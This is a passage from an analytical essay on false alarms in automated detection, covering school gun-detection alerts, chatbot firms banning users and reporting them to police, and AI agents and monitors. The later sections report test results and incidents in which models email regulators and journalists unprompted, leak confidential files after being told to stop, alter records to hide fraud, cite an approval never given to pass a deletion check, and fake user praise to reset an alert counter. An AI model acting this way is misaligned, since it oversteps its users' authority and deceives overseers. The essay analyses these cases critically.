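The company and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended. Omnilert argued that the program did its job by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. That is a fair defence of the detector, since any program that finds guns on camera will sometimes flag something else. It is a weaker defence of the whole product, because Omnilert's own staff had looked at the picture and forwarded it, and the program's notifications made it easy to miss a cancellation.

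The program's score may also have misled people. According to the lawsuit, the software reported a 90% probability of a gun. Anyone who mistakes such a score for the chance that the alert is right will want to call the police at once.

Accounts differ on what triggered the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general's report attributed the alert to the movement and angle of Allen's hand, and said he was holding an unidentified object.

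The report also found no sign of bias, because the software detects only objects and does not take race into account. Error rates could still differ by race, since a camera may show an object less clearly against dark skin in poor light. Checking this would require comparing false alerts for different groups of students. Allen's grandfather separately questioned whether the principal would have reported a group of white boys, which no test of the software could answer.

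The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It also accepted the inspector general's recommendations to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

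A few weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Officers moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Better handling of cancellations would not prevent such a response if the reviewers had thought the alert was real.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on November 17, 2026. They want damages and a court order barring the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures. The district still stands by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

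### How often gun alerts are false

The inspector general's figures are the best available for a school district. Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the software's detections. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At those rates, 10,000 detections would lead to about 400 alerts to the district, and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

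The students' lawsuit treats the last figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A realistic toy gun may well break school rules, even if nobody needs to call the police. The share of alerts about harmless objects is probably high, but the published figures don't include it.

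The detector can be mostly wrong in this sense without making many mistakes per camera. The district received "thousands" of alerts over the two years. If there were 5,000, the software would have made about 125,000 detections, and with 9,500 cameras running every day, each camera would have flagged something about once every eight weeks. Few people would consider that rate high, but guns are so rare in schools that almost everything the software flagged would be something else.

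New York's police published more complete figures from a 2024 trial of Evolv's walk-through scanners in subway stations. In 2,749 scans, the machines gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. About one in 23 riders without a weapon set off an alarm, and about 9% of the alarms were correct. The scanners detect concealed objects and work differently from school cameras, so these rates don't apply to Omnilert. The consequences also differ, because an officer standing beside a scanner can check a bag without drawing a gun.

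These figures give little information about missed guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a student killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. The suit alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that detection systems in Nashville's schools had found at least six real guns by March 2026. Finding six guns would justify many false alerts that a reviewer cancels in two minutes, but far fewer armed responses. Readers would need to know the number of armed responses in Nashville to judge the system there.

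### When any one recipient can call the police

*Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report by the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, stresses that a person must verify every alert and says that several people receive and follow up on alerts from camera systems, for redundancy. This helps when the gun is real, because somebody will probably respond even if others miss the message. But it also makes a false alert more likely to bring the police, since one person's mistake is enough to send them.

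Suppose each of 15 recipients has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistakenly reporting a cancelled alert to the police. Over 5,000 cancelled alerts, that would lead to seven or eight police responses. Adding reviewers would not help if every recipient could still bypass them.

Discord had a similar fault, because its software kept users banned after staff had cleared them. In both cases a person made the right decision, but the sanction went ahead anyway. In Michigan, however, the main problem was that nobody had made a decision at all in most cases. Requiring an employee to examine each accusation would have prevented many of Michigan's errors, though the 44% reversal rate shows that a cursory look was not enough. At Kenwood, the police would still have come even if more reviewers had agreed that there was no gun.

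Michigan also had far less reason to hurry. The agency could have taken the time to reach a claimant by post or telephone about an overpayment from months earlier, whereas a school may have only minutes to respond to a gunman. The school's check was quicker, however, and waiting two minutes for its result would have avoided the encounter.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. It also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, and designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The dispatch check is the most useful proposal because it doesn't depend on a principal noticing a text message. With that check in place, when the school's officer called the precinct after 7:17, the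 dispatcher would have seen that the district had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier.

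## Chatbot companies that ban users and alert the police

Companies that run AI chatbots try to work out from a conversation whether somebody is going to hurt people, which is harder than recognising a gun in an image, as a school's gun alarm does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both ban users over what they type and report some of them to the police. The pressure to report more people grew in February 2026, when an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's account eight months earlier without telling the police.

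### From a flagged chat to a police report

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems search what users type and do for signs of rule-breaking. These systems include classifiers, hash matching, lists of blocked terms and AI models that reason about a conversation. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If OpenAI finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

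A chatbot company's reviewer who reads the surrounding conversation has more context than Google's reviewer, who judged the San Francisco father's photographs without seeing his messages to the doctor. But the chatbot company's reviewer still knows almost nothing about the user except what the user typed.

OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it did not report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT instead points users who send suicidal messages to crisis lines, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

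US law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find to NCMEC. In its usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Anthropic also promises to report AI-generated CSAM and attempts to entice a minor. Reports about planned violence are voluntary, and Anthropic has published much less about how it makes them. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how fast, or what threshold they apply.

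### What the companies count

Anthropic does publish how many users it bans. The figures for 2025 come from Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Items reported to NCMEC | 613 | 5,005 |

In the second half of the year, Anthropic overturned about one ban for every 850 it imposed, but it received only one appeal for every 28 bans. As with Meta's figures, the reversals don't show how many bans were wrong. The total number of bans also doesn't show how many people lost an account over violence, because it includes very different offences, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't allow it.

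Anthropic's reports to NCMEC rose eightfold from the first half to the second. For the first half, it described using only hash matching on uploads, and in the second it had added classifiers. More users may explain part of the rise, but some of the new reports probably depend on a classifier's output, and Anthropic doesn't count those separately.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page doesn't give totals for bans or appeals. It lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, though OpenAI explains elsewhere that several reports can concern the same user or item. Reports about violence are far rarer. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) found that the company disclosed this number but not how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting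 in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including particular figures.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the future killer's account, and the company's reviewers concluded that the user had broken its rules. OpenAI had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press. The reviewers also had to decide whether to tell the police, but they saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, later wrote to the Canadian government. OpenAI therefore banned the account and told nobody. The shooting took place on February 10, 2026, according to Ali, in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

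OpenAI's staff had disagreed about whether to contact the police. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the conversations described violent scenarios and that employees discussed telling the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

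The leaders may have been wrong, but outsiders can't judge this without the conversations, which British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It would also help to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned around that time. Keeping quiet looks reckless if its staff had seen five accounts like this one, but much more understandable if they had seen 5,000 and the other 4,999 users never hurt anyone.

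The ban protected nobody. The killer had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. When a company only bans a potentially violent person, it shows them that it has noticed without alerting anyone who could help or stop them.

In the letter, dated February 26, O'Leary explained how the referral rule had changed. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before reporting them. Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated thresholds.

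The letter dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", so it seems to have begun before the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention anyone rechecking the accounts OpenAI had banned under the old rule. Rechecking them might have led the company to report this one in time.

### What a lower bar does

A rule that would have caught the Tumbler Ridge killer will also catch many people who would never have hurt anyone. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom plan an attack in a given year. A detector that finds 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

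The company could set a higher bar and flag fewer people, but it would then miss more attackers:

| Bar for a flag | Attackers found | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (target, means and timing all stated) | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| Middle | 70 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Low | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 30 more attackers and flags 900 more innocent people, or 30 for each extra attacker. Lowering it again finds 20 more attackers and flags 450 more innocent people for each of them. The ratio rises because the explicit cases are caught first, and the remaining attackers sound more and more like everyone else.

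Some people would accept even the last step, because preventing a school shooting could well be worth giving 450 families an awkward half-hour with two polite officers. The argument is much weaker if the officers arrive with guns drawn or arrest the person. It also holds only if finding an attacker stops the attack. If police had visited the Tumbler Ridge killer in the summer of 2025, they would have had to recognise the danger eight months before the attack.

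Human review reduces the number of police visits to innocent people, but probably not enough at the lowest threshold. If reviewers cleared 95% of the 10,000 innocent people and flagged 90% of the attackers, they would report 500 innocent people and 81 attackers to the police, and about six in seven visits would still be to an innocent person. Reviewers would also need time to read carefully. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

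OpenAI's actual practice is far from the bottom row. It made a little over 200 referrals in three months and has hundreds of millions of users, so it reported roughly one user in a million at most. That is reassuring for the average user, but the rate doesn't show how many of the reported users were dangerous.

### Why intentions are harder to judge than pictures

Nobody can compile a list of threats to match messages against, as analysts do for abuse images, because the same sentence can be harmless or come from someone planning violence. "I'm going to kill him on Friday" could come from a novelist, an amateur boxer, an employee angry with his boss, or someone planning a murder. A question about how quickly police reach a school could come from a crime writer, a criminology student, a worried parent, or someone planning an attack.

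OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and that a message may look harmless until one sees the rest of the conversation. Anger and despair are probably the hardest to interpret. People often talk about doing terrible things they will never do, and a chatbot is available at five in the morning, when nobody else is. Jokes are also difficult, since many work only if they sound serious.

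Nobody can reliably find out afterwards whether a flag about intent was right, either. The flag is a prediction, so experts who disagree about it can't settle the matter by looking again, as they might with a picture. If the police visit a man and he never attacks anybody, they may have prevented an attack or frightened someone who was only venting. A developer training a classifier on past cases has the same problem, because most of the labels will be reviewers' opinions about what a person might have done. OpenAI's claim that its referrals are disrupting violent plots is therefore hard to test, even with full access to its records.

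More context helps if it is accurate. OpenAI has tested short "safety summaries" that give ChatGPT background for sensitive conversations, and they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations. That may be good enough for their tested purpose of helping ChatGPT choose a more careful reply, but a mistake would matter much more if a reviewer relied on the summary when deciding whether to call the police.

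### Police visits that began with a chat

Few wrong bans or police visits over chatbot conversations are public, though the people affected may keep quiet, as wrongly flagged parents probably do.

The clearest case comes from South Korea, where on November 24, 2026, a man in his forties who disliked one of Claude's answers typed that he would come to Anthropic's headquarters and blow it up. Anthropic passed the message and his details to the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. 김 (2026) reports in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* that officers traced his internet address and went to his flat on December 2, with a special unit on standby. They found no explosives. The man said he had been angry and had sworn at the AI as a joke. The police judged that he was not dangerous and closed the case on the spot.

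New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes the visit as a raid. Two days later, 包头日报's *韩国男子扬言炸毁Anthropic总部 被AI举报给FBI* (2026) reported that the police were still considering criminal charges against the man.

Whether this was a false positive depends on whether the rule covers all threats or only credible ones. The man did threaten to bomb a building, so Anthropic could easily defend banning him for making threats. But if the officers assessed him correctly, he was never a credible danger, and in that sense the report to the FBI was a mistake. The visit also came eight days after the message, which would have been far too late if he had meant it.

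Anthropic had reported a similar threat in August. Brinsa, drawing on the San Francisco Standard, writes that a user claimed on a Friday afternoon to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The company told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the user. He told the newspaper he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him. Anthropic said the case showed its safeguards process "working as intended".

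In both cases Anthropic was judging a threat against itself. Its staff have good reason to be careful, because days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said an executive would be killed. But people who feel threatened may not be the best judges of whether a stranger is joking, and someone outside the company could decide more calmly.

About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she said that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company reported her. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home, and *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that she faces a second-degree felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators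 that she used Claude as a diary. That could be true, but it was reasonable for the reviewers to take a threat followed by a new gun seriously.

A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody before anyone had established whether he was dangerous. OpenAI had told the FBI that he had discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, and the FBI informed Brazil's justice ministry. *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI'ı harekete geçirdi* (Demirel, 2026) reports that he was released because of delays in the investigation, not because the authorities had cleared him. He has to wear an electronic tag and may not approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty. Rijo notes that OpenAI linked to a news report on this case to support its claim that referrals make a positive difference. The case may turn out to be a good example, but the accusation is so far unproven.

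The farmer's lawyer also says that investigators received only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This gap is serious because nobody can tell from his messages alone whether he was writing a story with the chatbot, whether it encouraged him or whether he was answering its questions. Experts quoted in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stress that investigators need the full context of such conversations.

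Police in Florida also had only one side of the conversation when they investigated a 25-year-old man whom OpenAI had reported for describing how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), they visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he had sent her. The screenshots gave police evidence that didn't depend on how anyone interpreted the chat. The man pleaded guilty in August 2026 to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and written death threats, and received eight years' probation.

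In every one of these cases employees contacted the authorities, not the chatbot itself.

### Therapists, chatbots and the duty to warn

People who want the law to require such reports often compare chatbot companies with therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Fortune (2026) describes the ruling as a framework for thinking about AI companies' responsibility and notes that most US states now recognise some version of the duty.

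The comparison is persuasive. An OpenAI reviewer who reads a detailed plan to kill a named woman knows something that could save her life, and the user's choice to confide in a computer is a poor reason to keep it from her. A legal duty would also take the decision away from executives, who have to consider their company's reputation as well as the potential victim.

But a therapist has met the patient, can ask another question, and sees perhaps 50 people a year. A therapist who wrongly reported one patient in 100,000 would make one mistake every 2,000 years on average. In the billion-user example, a company with the same error rate would make 27 mistakes a day. The company would also often have no identifiable victim to warn, so it would have to send the police to the user.

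The Tarasoff case is also an awkward precedent for a duty to call the police, because such a duty would have changed nothing there. Lawfare explains that the doctors had concluded that Poddar should be confined and had told the campus police, orally and in writing. The police released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from Tarasoff. A warning to Tarasoff might have made a difference. Lawfare adds that the ruling remains highly controversial among legal and medical scholars.

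If such a duty applied only when a reviewer had concluded that a named person was in danger, it would lead to few false reports, but it might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. If companies were also liable for dangers they should have recognised, the threat of an enormous lawsuit would push them to report every doubtful conversation. That pressure would be much stronger than the pressure they now face from fines for failing to report CSAM.

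Opponents also worry that some people would stop confiding in chatbots. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a survey in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and notes that many users turn to them for emotional support. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may never act on them and may badly need to tell someone. If one in 10,000 of a billion users kept quiet for fear of the police, that would be 100,000 people, ten times as many as the hypothetical detector wrongly flags. The true number could be far smaller or larger. Some of those people would be dangerous, and they would get neither a calming reply from the chatbot nor a visit from the police.

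After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI told the Globe and Mail, in a statement Edelson quotes, that reporting users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That is correct in general, especially for a teenager who is already in crisis, though it sounds feeble beside eight deaths and OpenAI said it at a poor moment.

### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police after flagging the killer's conversations, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change Canada's Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable for what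 AI does. Even without a new law, a large award against OpenAI would push every chatbot company towards reporting more users to the police.

The Virginia agency counted around 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states in 2026, 16 of which were signed into law. The count covers chatbot legislation in general, so it doesn't show how many states want companies to call the police.

A California bill, AB 1988, takes a gentler approach to users who may harm themselves. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the April 14 version, which covers companion chatbots. The operator would have to warn the user and, after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours, pause the conversation and direct the user to the 988 crisis line. The chatbot could not reply again until a human moderator had read the message in context and decided what to do, according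 to a California State Assembly analysis. A cable industry group opposed the bill because it considered the definition of a companion chatbot too broad.

Pausing a conversation until a moderator reviews it is much easier to undo than a ban or a police visit, so most users who are wrongly flagged lose only some time. But someone who really is suicidal would lose the conversation when they most need it, and if the moderator took six hours to reach the message, the pause could do more harm than the flag was meant to prevent.

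OpenAI has chosen a similar measure for violence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A wrongly flagged novelist would lose access temporarily rather than permanently. The pause would also give reviewers time to read the earlier conversations before deciding whether to call anyone.

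## Monitors on AI agents and models that report people

When a chatbot company reports a user to the police, an employee makes the decision. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and a command line, could report somebody without asking anyone, and several have done so in tests. Companies also run automated monitors over their agents, which can stop an agent's work or cut off its access. A false report by an agent does much more harm than a false alarm from a monitor, because nobody can recall an email to a regulator, whereas a wrongly paused agent can usually resume after a check.

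### Reporting a drug company that didn't exist

Anthropic described the behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, which sets out its tests of the model. It appeared when the simulated user was doing something egregiously wrong, the model had a command line, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". In these tests, Opus 4 would "frequently" take drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

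In the published example, Opus 4 worked as an information assistant at an invented drug company. Its instructions were to follow its conscience, even when that conflicted with routine procedures. A simulated user asked a simple question that had little to do with fraud. The model went through the company's files and, before the user could step in, emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and the health department's inspector general, copying in a financial regulator and ProPublica, a news organisation. The email accused executives of planning to hide 55 serious adverse events and misreport three deaths.

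Anthropic gives no rate for this beyond "frequently". It also counted surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for, finding 58 in 414 test conversations with Opus 4 (14%) and 36 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. But that count includes every kind of drastic action, and many of the scenarios encouraged misbehavior, so 14% isn't the chance that Opus 4 will report its user.

Other companies' models did the same. *How often do LLMs snitch?* (Willison, 2025) describes SnitchBench, a test that the developer Theo Browne built in response to the system card. The model acts as a company's internal auditing tool, with a log and an email client, and reads documents that clearly describe a crime. When told to act boldly, nine models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9%. Opus 4 contacted the government every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini about a quarter of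 the time. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government 100% of the time and the media 80% of the time.

Willison attributes the result to the instruction to act boldly. That probably explains most of it, but it isn't very reassuring, because a manager could easily tell an agent to take initiative without imagining that it might write to a regulator.

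The emails also differed on the number of deaths. Willison gave several models the same four documents, and Opus 4's email to the authorities reported at least 12 deaths, while o4-mini's email to the company's own compliance and legal staff reported seven. The documents may contain different totals from different dates, but a regulator with only one of the emails couldn't know that.

### Newer models

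In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models in a scenario where an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The agent finds the evidence and raises it, but the company's leaders tell the agent to drop the matter. In nine of 260 runs, the agent sent confidential information outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six models did so once each, and the other six never did.

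The difference between 78% and 3% doesn't show that the rate has fallen, because the scenario and the instructions were also different. Each model was also run only 20 times, so a model that never leaked could still have a true leak rate as high as 16%.

The count also leaves out cases in which a person sent the information. In one run, the company's systems blocked an email from Claude Opus 4.5 to outside auditors. The model then gave the evidence to a frightened junior employee and helped her word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with other AI companies. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable way to count such cases automatically.

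In another test, agents worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 first sent the investors the founder's misleading figures, then found stronger evidence and passed it to the lawyer handling the closure. The founder told it to stop, but it later warned the investors anyway. Yet in 13 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 altered company records in ways that could hide the evidence. It would be unwise to rely on this model to report fraud, because when given much the same files it sometimes covers up the fraud and sometimes reports it.

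*Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* tested open-source models on 128 scenarios in 16 fields and found that the models overrode their instructions up to 47.7% of the time. That figure combines reporting, leaking data and tampering with evidence, so it is an upper limit on the rate of reporting alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, also provides some evidence from real work, based on monitoring of the company's own staff's use. The model worked around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and did so to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary work, in which few agents come across anything that looks like a serious crime.

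### Why an agent is a poor judge of fraud

In SnitchBench and the drug company test, the company was always guilty, so these tests measure something like recall. They can't measure how often a model would accuse an innocent company, which matters more to anyone thinking of giving an agent an email account. A better test would include hundreds of innocent companies with suspicious-looking files, and would put the innocent explanation for each company's files somewhere the agent might not look.

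Serious fraud is rare, as CSAM is. Suppose agents work on a million business projects, and 100 of those projects involve serious fraud. If the agents recognise 90 of the 100 and wrongly suspect one innocent project in 1,000, they make 90 correct accusations and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about one accusation in 12 is correct.

One in 1,000 may also be optimistic, because an agent usually sees only the files it opens for its task. Adverse events missing from a report might mean fraud, or a medical committee might have decided that the drug did not cause them and recorded this in another folder. A payment to a founder might be the repayment of a loan. An accountant with the same doubts could ask a colleague, but the agent in Anthropic's example wrote to the regulators first.

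Forgery is a bigger problem, because someone who wants to hurt a rival could put a false memo where the rival's agent will read it, and the agent may have no independent way to check it. The models in the tests sent their emails based entirely on documents the testers had invented. Human whistleblowers can be fooled too, but they have often known the people involved for years and attended some of the meetings.

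Copies of one model will also make similar errors. If the model misreads a common accounting form as evidence of theft, its copies may file false reports from hundreds of companies in the same month. A regulator could easily mistake those reports for independent warnings about a new kind of fraud.

### What developers allow, and the case for reporting

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, says a model must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", for example by whistleblowing, and should refuse to help instead. Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, tells Claude to raise concerns or decline, and to prefer "the most cautious action available". Lynch and colleagues, who quote both documents, note that Google has published nothing comparable for its Gemini models.

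A false positive does little harm if the agent only refuses to help. If it wrongly suspects the founder of fraud, he has to write his own email to the investors. But a real fraud may continue after a refusal, and the person best placed to stop it may never find out.

*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for allowing AI systems to report more. Agents inside an AI company can read file systems and staff messages, and monitors can read the logs of people and other AI systems, so they may have evidence that no employee has seen. In the paper's example, an agent finds that its user has turned off alerts for unauthorised access and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports this through the company's internal whistleblowing channel without telling the user. That seems right, because raising the concern with the user would only warn the suspect.

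*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that if companies can reasonably use AI to audit their records, they can also reasonably use it for whistleblowing. It concedes that the law has not settled who is liable when such a report is wrong, which matters to an accused person who may have lost a job because of it.

An internal channel removes much of the danger of false reports. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* suggests that Anthropic's testers may never have offered Opus 4 an internal hotline, which any sizeable drug company would have. It also asks what a compliance officer would do with a report from an AI agent. The officer could sensibly use it to find the relevant documents, then read the originals, check who wrote them and look for an innocent explanation. If 11 of every 12 reports are unfounded, this work is tedious but tolerable as long as the people named come to no harm in the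 meantime, whereas they would be badly harmed if the agent sent the same reports to the press.

### Halting an agent

Monitors look for misconduct by the AI agent itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Deciding to give that order can take much longer. According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and must pause the activity if it can't dismiss a possible breach as a false positive within another 30 minutes. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after suspicious activity is detected.

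eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* lists the monitors involved. They include classifiers that read a model's internal activity and automated investigators that follow its reasoning and its use of tools. TechSpot puts the cost at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

OpenAI's rule is to halt an agent when a doubt remains unresolved. The rule suits agents well because a pause does little harm and staff can end it as soon as they find the mistake, but it would be a very bad rule for closing people's accounts.

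Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A flag from such a monitor should be checked before it leads to a severe sanction, such as closing a customer's account.

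Even when an agent has broken a rule, the monitor may blame the wrong party. In one case that Anthropic reports, a user told Fable 5.1 only to "post" a code review. The model started a second agent with a message that named the user as its author. An automated check blocked the command. In another case, the model got past a check on a deletion by quoting an approval the user had never given. Anyone who read only those messages would conclude that the user had ordered the action. Before penalising a user for an agent's action, a company should look at what the user typed.

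The threatened sanction can also change a monitor's verdict. Lynch and colleagues gave AI models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had complied. When the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals away, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrongly said Sonnet had complied 85.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% without that statement. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, though the model then often gave no valid answer.

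These were missed violations rather than false positives, and the transcripts concerned issues on which Claude models tend to take a moral stand. GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11.1% of the time. But if describing the consequences in a prompt can lead a monitor to miss violations, it could plausibly lead to false positives in other cases. Companies should probably define the violation precisely in the monitor's instructions and leave out the sanction.

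### A hundred false alarms a day

If a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, staff receive 100 false alarms a day. If an agent also does something dangerous once a week, and the monitor always catches it, about one alarm in 700 is real.

At 15 minutes each, the false alarms take 25 hours of work a day, slightly more than three people can do in eight-hour shifts. By the start of the tenth week, the staff have dealt with 6,300 false alarms and nine real ones. They have probably learned to recognise the usual false alarms from the first few lines and now close them in 20 seconds, so they may give the real alarm in the tenth week only 20 seconds too. This is alarm fatigue, and it is hard to blame them for it, since someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right more than 99.8% of the time.

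A rule that halts any job with an unresolved alarm adds to the pressure to dismiss alarms. If a colleague's expensive job will stop in ten minutes, the easiest way to keep it running is to call the alarm a false positive. Staff may also switch off the check that raises the most false alarms, which removes its correct alarms too.

The share of alarms that staff dismiss doesn't show whether they are reading carefully, because most alarms are false and even careful staff would dismiss them. A company could test staff by adding staged violations to the queue. If they catch 19 out of 20 in the first week but only 11 out of 20 in the tenth, they are probably reading less carefully. The company should also group alarms by cause, since 60 out of 100 might come from one nightly backup that a single correction would fix.

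An agent shouldn't be the only one keeping track of unanswered alerts. Anthropic reports that somebody asked Fable 5.1 to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. The model claimed that a user had told it "well done Claude!", making up the user's name, and then reset the counter to zero. Anthropic saw erratic behaviour of this kind in fewer than one in 100,000 monitored responses.

False alarms are also more likely in long tasks. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a task of 100 actions has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, and a task of 5,000 actions has a 39% chance. The 1% figure is realistic, since Anthropic set a monitor in its 2025 tests to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts. If every alarm stopped the work until someone reviewed it, an agent on a long task would spend much of its time waiting.

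Errors often occur in clusters. Anthropic's 2026 card mentions a malfunctioning security check that blocked every command an agent tried to run for version control, the system programmers use to save and share changes to code. Even when errors average one in 10,000 actions, one team's agent can run into all of them in a single afternoon.

### Filters that block legitimate security work

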